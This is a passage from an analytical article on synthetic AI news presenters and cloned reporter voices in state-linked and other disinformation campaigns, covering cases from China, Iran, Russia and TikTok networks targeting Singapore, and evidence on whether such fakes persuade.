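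Spamouflage, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376, has used synthetic anchors since at least February 2023, according to Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024). Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, one anchor made unsubstantiated claims that the candidate William Lai had fathered illegitimate children, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The group made its anchors with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

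Microsoft had not previously seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* adds that Microsoft did not conclude that AI had transformed disinformation. Lai won, but the result does not show how many votes he lost because of the clips, if any.

### The broadcast that Iranian hackers took over

In December 2023, viewers in the United Arab Emirates watching European channels through an HKIRBOXX streaming box saw the message "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI anchor then presented a bulletin about the suffering of Palestinian children, according to L'Orient Today's *Microsoft publishes report on Iranian cyberattacks*.

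Microsoft attributed the attack to Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group run by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The bulletin carried the brand "For Humanity" and included unverified images of Palestinians whom Israeli forces had supposedly injured or killed. Viewers in the UAE, Canada and Britain reported disruptions to channels including the BBC. Microsoft's analysis, quoted by IranWire, described this as the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI played a key part. The hackers had broken into a US-based internet television streaming service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Iranian Hacker Group Cotton Sandstorm Reportedly Integrating AI into Cyber Influence Operations*.

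The group reached its audience entirely through the hack, and could have shown the same people a recording of a human reading the script. Since it announced the hack, it was not relying on viewers to mistake the anchor for the BBC's. The advantage of the avatar was that, unlike a human newsreader, it could not be identified and arrested.

### Real newsrooms, copied voices

Newer campaigns mostly impersonate real outlets instead of inventing their own. In *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 906 fake reports that Russian operations published under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. The operations impersonated Euronews, the European news channel, most often, in 82 reports. The total includes written articles, so it is not a count of synthetic presenters.

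NewsGuard first reported that the number had risen by 850 per cent in a year, from 44 in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026. It later withdrew that headline because it had searched less thoroughly in 2025, as Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) explains. NewsGuard has a stake in the subject, since 25 of the fakes used its name.

*Euronews journalists' voices stolen in fake anti-Ukraine videos* (Paternoster and Thomas, 2026) describes one such fake. After a deadly fire at a bar in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, somebody added about 15 seconds to a genuine Euronews report, using an AI copy of the reporter's voice to say that a jealous Ukrainian refugee might have started the fire. Swiss investigators thought sparklers on champagne bottles had caused it, and nothing suggested that a refugee was involved.

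Euronews' fact-checkers compared the clip with real recordings of the reporter and found that the accent and rhythm were wrong. The voice also mispronounced the name of the bar, Le Constellation. The Telegram channel that shared the clip had only 34,861 subscribers, but a fake edition of the Euronews programme *Europe Today* drew millions of views in July. In it, an AI-generated voice claimed that $11 million had gone to the parents of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed the fake edition to Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that posts around a dozen crude videos a day.

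Fabricated news clips also imitated American local stations before the November midterm elections. One in the style of Cleveland 19 used an AI voiceover to accuse Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault, and NewsGuard linked it to a Russian operation, according to checks by the fact-checking site Lead Stories summarised in Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026). A similar fake used the name of WABI, a station in Maine, but Lead Stories did not report a foreign link. 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other videos, probably also Russian, that attached false stories about two Democratic Senate candidates to real people's names and photographs.

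Some fakes target the people who expose them. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, describes clips in which Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter at the American channel MS NOW who had exposed Matryoshka's campaign, seemed to retract her reporting.

### Five hundred falsehoods about Singapore

In July the Singaporean broadcaster CNA published an investigation of 30 TikTok accounts on which AI-generated or altered women talked about Singapore and Malaysia. One video falsely claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that bypassed the city's port. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reports about 500 false or misleading videos. These were nearly 90 per cent of the more than 550 videos posted between October 2025 and June 2026, according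 to Thairath's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026).

The accounts shared scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, which suggests a single producer, though not necessarily a government. TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had sent it as examples.

Singapore had already been a target on YouTube. CNA analysed nearly 300 AI-generated Chinese-language videos from more than 30 channels and found that seven in ten attacked the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. YouTube closed the channels that CNA flagged (Malay Mail, 2026). CNA later found more videos in which a fake version of Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed praise of Singapore with falsehoods (CNA, *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, 2026).

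The table compares the cases for which both a number of videos and some measure of views exist.

| Case | Videos | Total views | Average per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf News, 2022 | 2 | At most 600 | At most 300 |
| AI-generated women on TikTok, 2025–26 | Over 550 | Over 3 million | About 5,500 |
| Fake Jack Ma on YouTube, 2026 | About 260 | Over 1 million | About 3,800 |
| Fake *Europe Today*, July 2026 | 1 | Millions | Millions |

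Audiences have clearly grown since Wolf News, but the figures are uncertain. CNA reported that experts suggested bots could be responsible for the views of the videos about Wong. A view on a short-video app may last only a second or two, and Mirage's viewers, who knew they were watching an experiment, stayed for about a minute.

### What a synthetic presenter adds

Synthetic presenters save money, which is the advantage people mention most. When Wolf News appeared, Synthesia's subscriptions started at $30 a month and a video took minutes to make. But human readers can be cheap too. In 2021 Graphika had exposed an operation in Pakistan that used commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. The saving matters more to a small group than to a government that already pays newsreaders on its own television channel.

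The TikTok network posted surprisingly few videos, 550 in nine months or about two a day, and one person with a phone could have recorded them all. But she could not have appeared as many different women across 30 accounts, and the campaign wanted viewers to think that many people were discussing the same thing. AI can produce far more, as The Daily News Now! shows with its 11,000 episodes a day, but influence campaigns seem to use only a small part of that capacity, perhaps because accounts that post too much get banned. Foreign influence on the 2024 US election also started more slowly than in 2016 or 2020, according to Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), although by then AI tools were cheap and easy to use.

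AI presenters' ability to speak many languages helps small operators more than states. China and Russia have long employed people to broadcast in dozens of languages, while a small team would struggle to find a convincing newsreader in even two or three. An avatar doesn't fix a bad script, however, and those on Wolf News spoke fluently but read poorly written English. Language models have since made it much easier to write correct scripts, although the copied Euronews voice still stumbled over a French name.

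Synthetic presenters probably speed up propaganda more than journalism. A newsroom spends most of its time finding out what happened, so a faster presenter saves it little, while someone who invents a story has no reporting to do. In NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026), Anthony Tung describes an automated pipeline that runs from script to voice to edited video. Speed matters because people form impressions early. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, synthetic footage of a strike on Tehran's Evin prison was online within an hour, and the BBC and Sky News shared it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

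Propaganda does not need a synthetic presenter. During the same war, Iranian state television broadcast AI-generated images of Israeli F-35 jets that Iran had supposedly shot down, and an ordinary newsreader can introduce such images.

Most of the authority in a fake bulletin comes from its format. A desk, a logo and a calm voice suggest that somebody has checked the facts. An actor could supply the calm voice, but rarely the voice of a particular reporter whom viewers already know. I think the technology adds most here, because a forger can copy that voice from broadcasts without meeting the reporter. Chen and colleagues found that a strong endorsement helped a realistic digital anchor seem as close to viewers as a human, which is consistent with this. The copied reporter can at least deny the fake in public, and her real recordings help to prove her right, as they did at Euronews.

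An avatar also makes a campaign somewhat easier to deny. Journalists can find a hired actor and ask who paid her, but they cannot question avatars such as Anna or Jason. Graphika still traced both to a supplier, which presumably knew who its customers were. Someone who uses free software on a private computer leaves no customer record. Ordinary hoaxers now provide cover as well, because a state's fakes would look much like theirs. In 2025 the publication Indicator found 88 TikTok accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists to spread false stories about kidnapped children. Its later investigation, *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions*, found accounts with a combined 5.5 million followers. The people running these accounts probably wanted money or attention.

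### Presenters who walk out

A synthetic presenter's inability to refuse a script is useful to a government only if human presenters sometimes refuse. On 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of the main evening news on Russia's Channel One with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. She later fled the country, and a court sentenced her in absentia to eight and a half years in prison for another protest.

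Ovsyannikova was an editor, not a presenter. The newsreader, Yekaterina Andreyeva, kept reading while Ovsyannikova shouted behind her, until the channel cut to a report. An avatar in Andreyeva's place would have said the same words. However, the protest needed a live studio, which a bulletin rendered in advance by software does not have.

Some presenters do leave. Lilia Gildeyeva, a longtime newsreader on the Russian channel NTV, resigned that same month after going abroad, and Liz Wahl quit RT America on air in 2014. Such resignations embarrass a broadcaster, but it can usually replace the presenter by the next bulletin.

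In August 2020, after a disputed presidential election and a violent crackdown on protesters in Belarus, many state television employees, including well-known presenters, resigned or went on strike. President Alexander Lukashenko brought in Russians to help keep the broadcaster running. With synthetic presenters, he would have needed only a few loyal people to write scripts and operate the software, in place of the presenters and most of the studio crew.

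Synthetic presenters cannot refuse to read a government's script. This advantage rarely matters, but it matters most when the government is close to losing control, which is also when the public would learn most from a refusal. The Venezuelan journalists behind Operación Retuit used synthetic presenters to protect themselves from the government, since the police could not arrest the avatars.

### Whether any of it persuades

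Cheaper and more varied fakes let propagandists do more, but almost nobody has studied whether synthetic newsreaders change what people believe.

The Hong Kong Baptist University researchers who commented on Xinhua's labels have designed one of the few relevant experiments. They planned to show Americans two short Xinhua clips with AI anchors, varying whether the news was political or environmental and whether the clips carried an AI label. They wanted to test whether the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines have no agenda, would make Chinese state news more credible. If it did, a label meant to warn viewers could help the propagandist. The researchers presented the plan at a conference in July 2025, before they had any results. Because the design has no human presenter, it can test the effect of labelling Xinhua's avatars but not whether the avatars persuade better than Xinhua's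 human staff.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people were less willing to adopt a policy after a digital anchor presented it than after a human anchor did. If that holds for propaganda, each view of a video with a synthetic presenter is somewhat less persuasive. Software can produce more videos but can't guarantee more viewers, so a campaign might gain little overall.

A Russian hoax targeting the American aid agency USAID reached 31 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. In *Russia's Latest Target*, NewsGuard's Maitland and Sadeghi make a good argument that one such hit makes up for 99 fakes that everybody ignores. The ratio is only an illustration, but the logic favours making many cheap fakes, since each one is another chance of a hit. The USAID case also suggests that a video's reach depends more on famous people sharing it than on the quality of its presenter.

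Experts at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whom CNA consulted about the TikTok network, think such campaigns may work even if people don't believe them. Repetition can make a false claim familiar and leave people unsure whether to trust their government. Fake Euronews clips may similarly make viewers doubt real ones. This would fit the Danish finding that people who suspect footage has been altered find it less credible even when it is genuine. The effect is hard to measure, though, and no one has traced a fall in trust to these campaigns.

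Most recent research on AI persuasion has tested chatbots rather than synthetic news presenters. Experiments have repeatedly found that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political views.

That finding doesn't carry over easily to a news bulletin. A chatbot can find out why someone disagrees and answer that objection, but a newsreader with a fixed script, human or synthetic, cannot. Ren Xiaorong could not either, because her answers were preset. An interactive presenter could, so the conversations Xinhua plans for its robots are more concerning than the robots' appearance.
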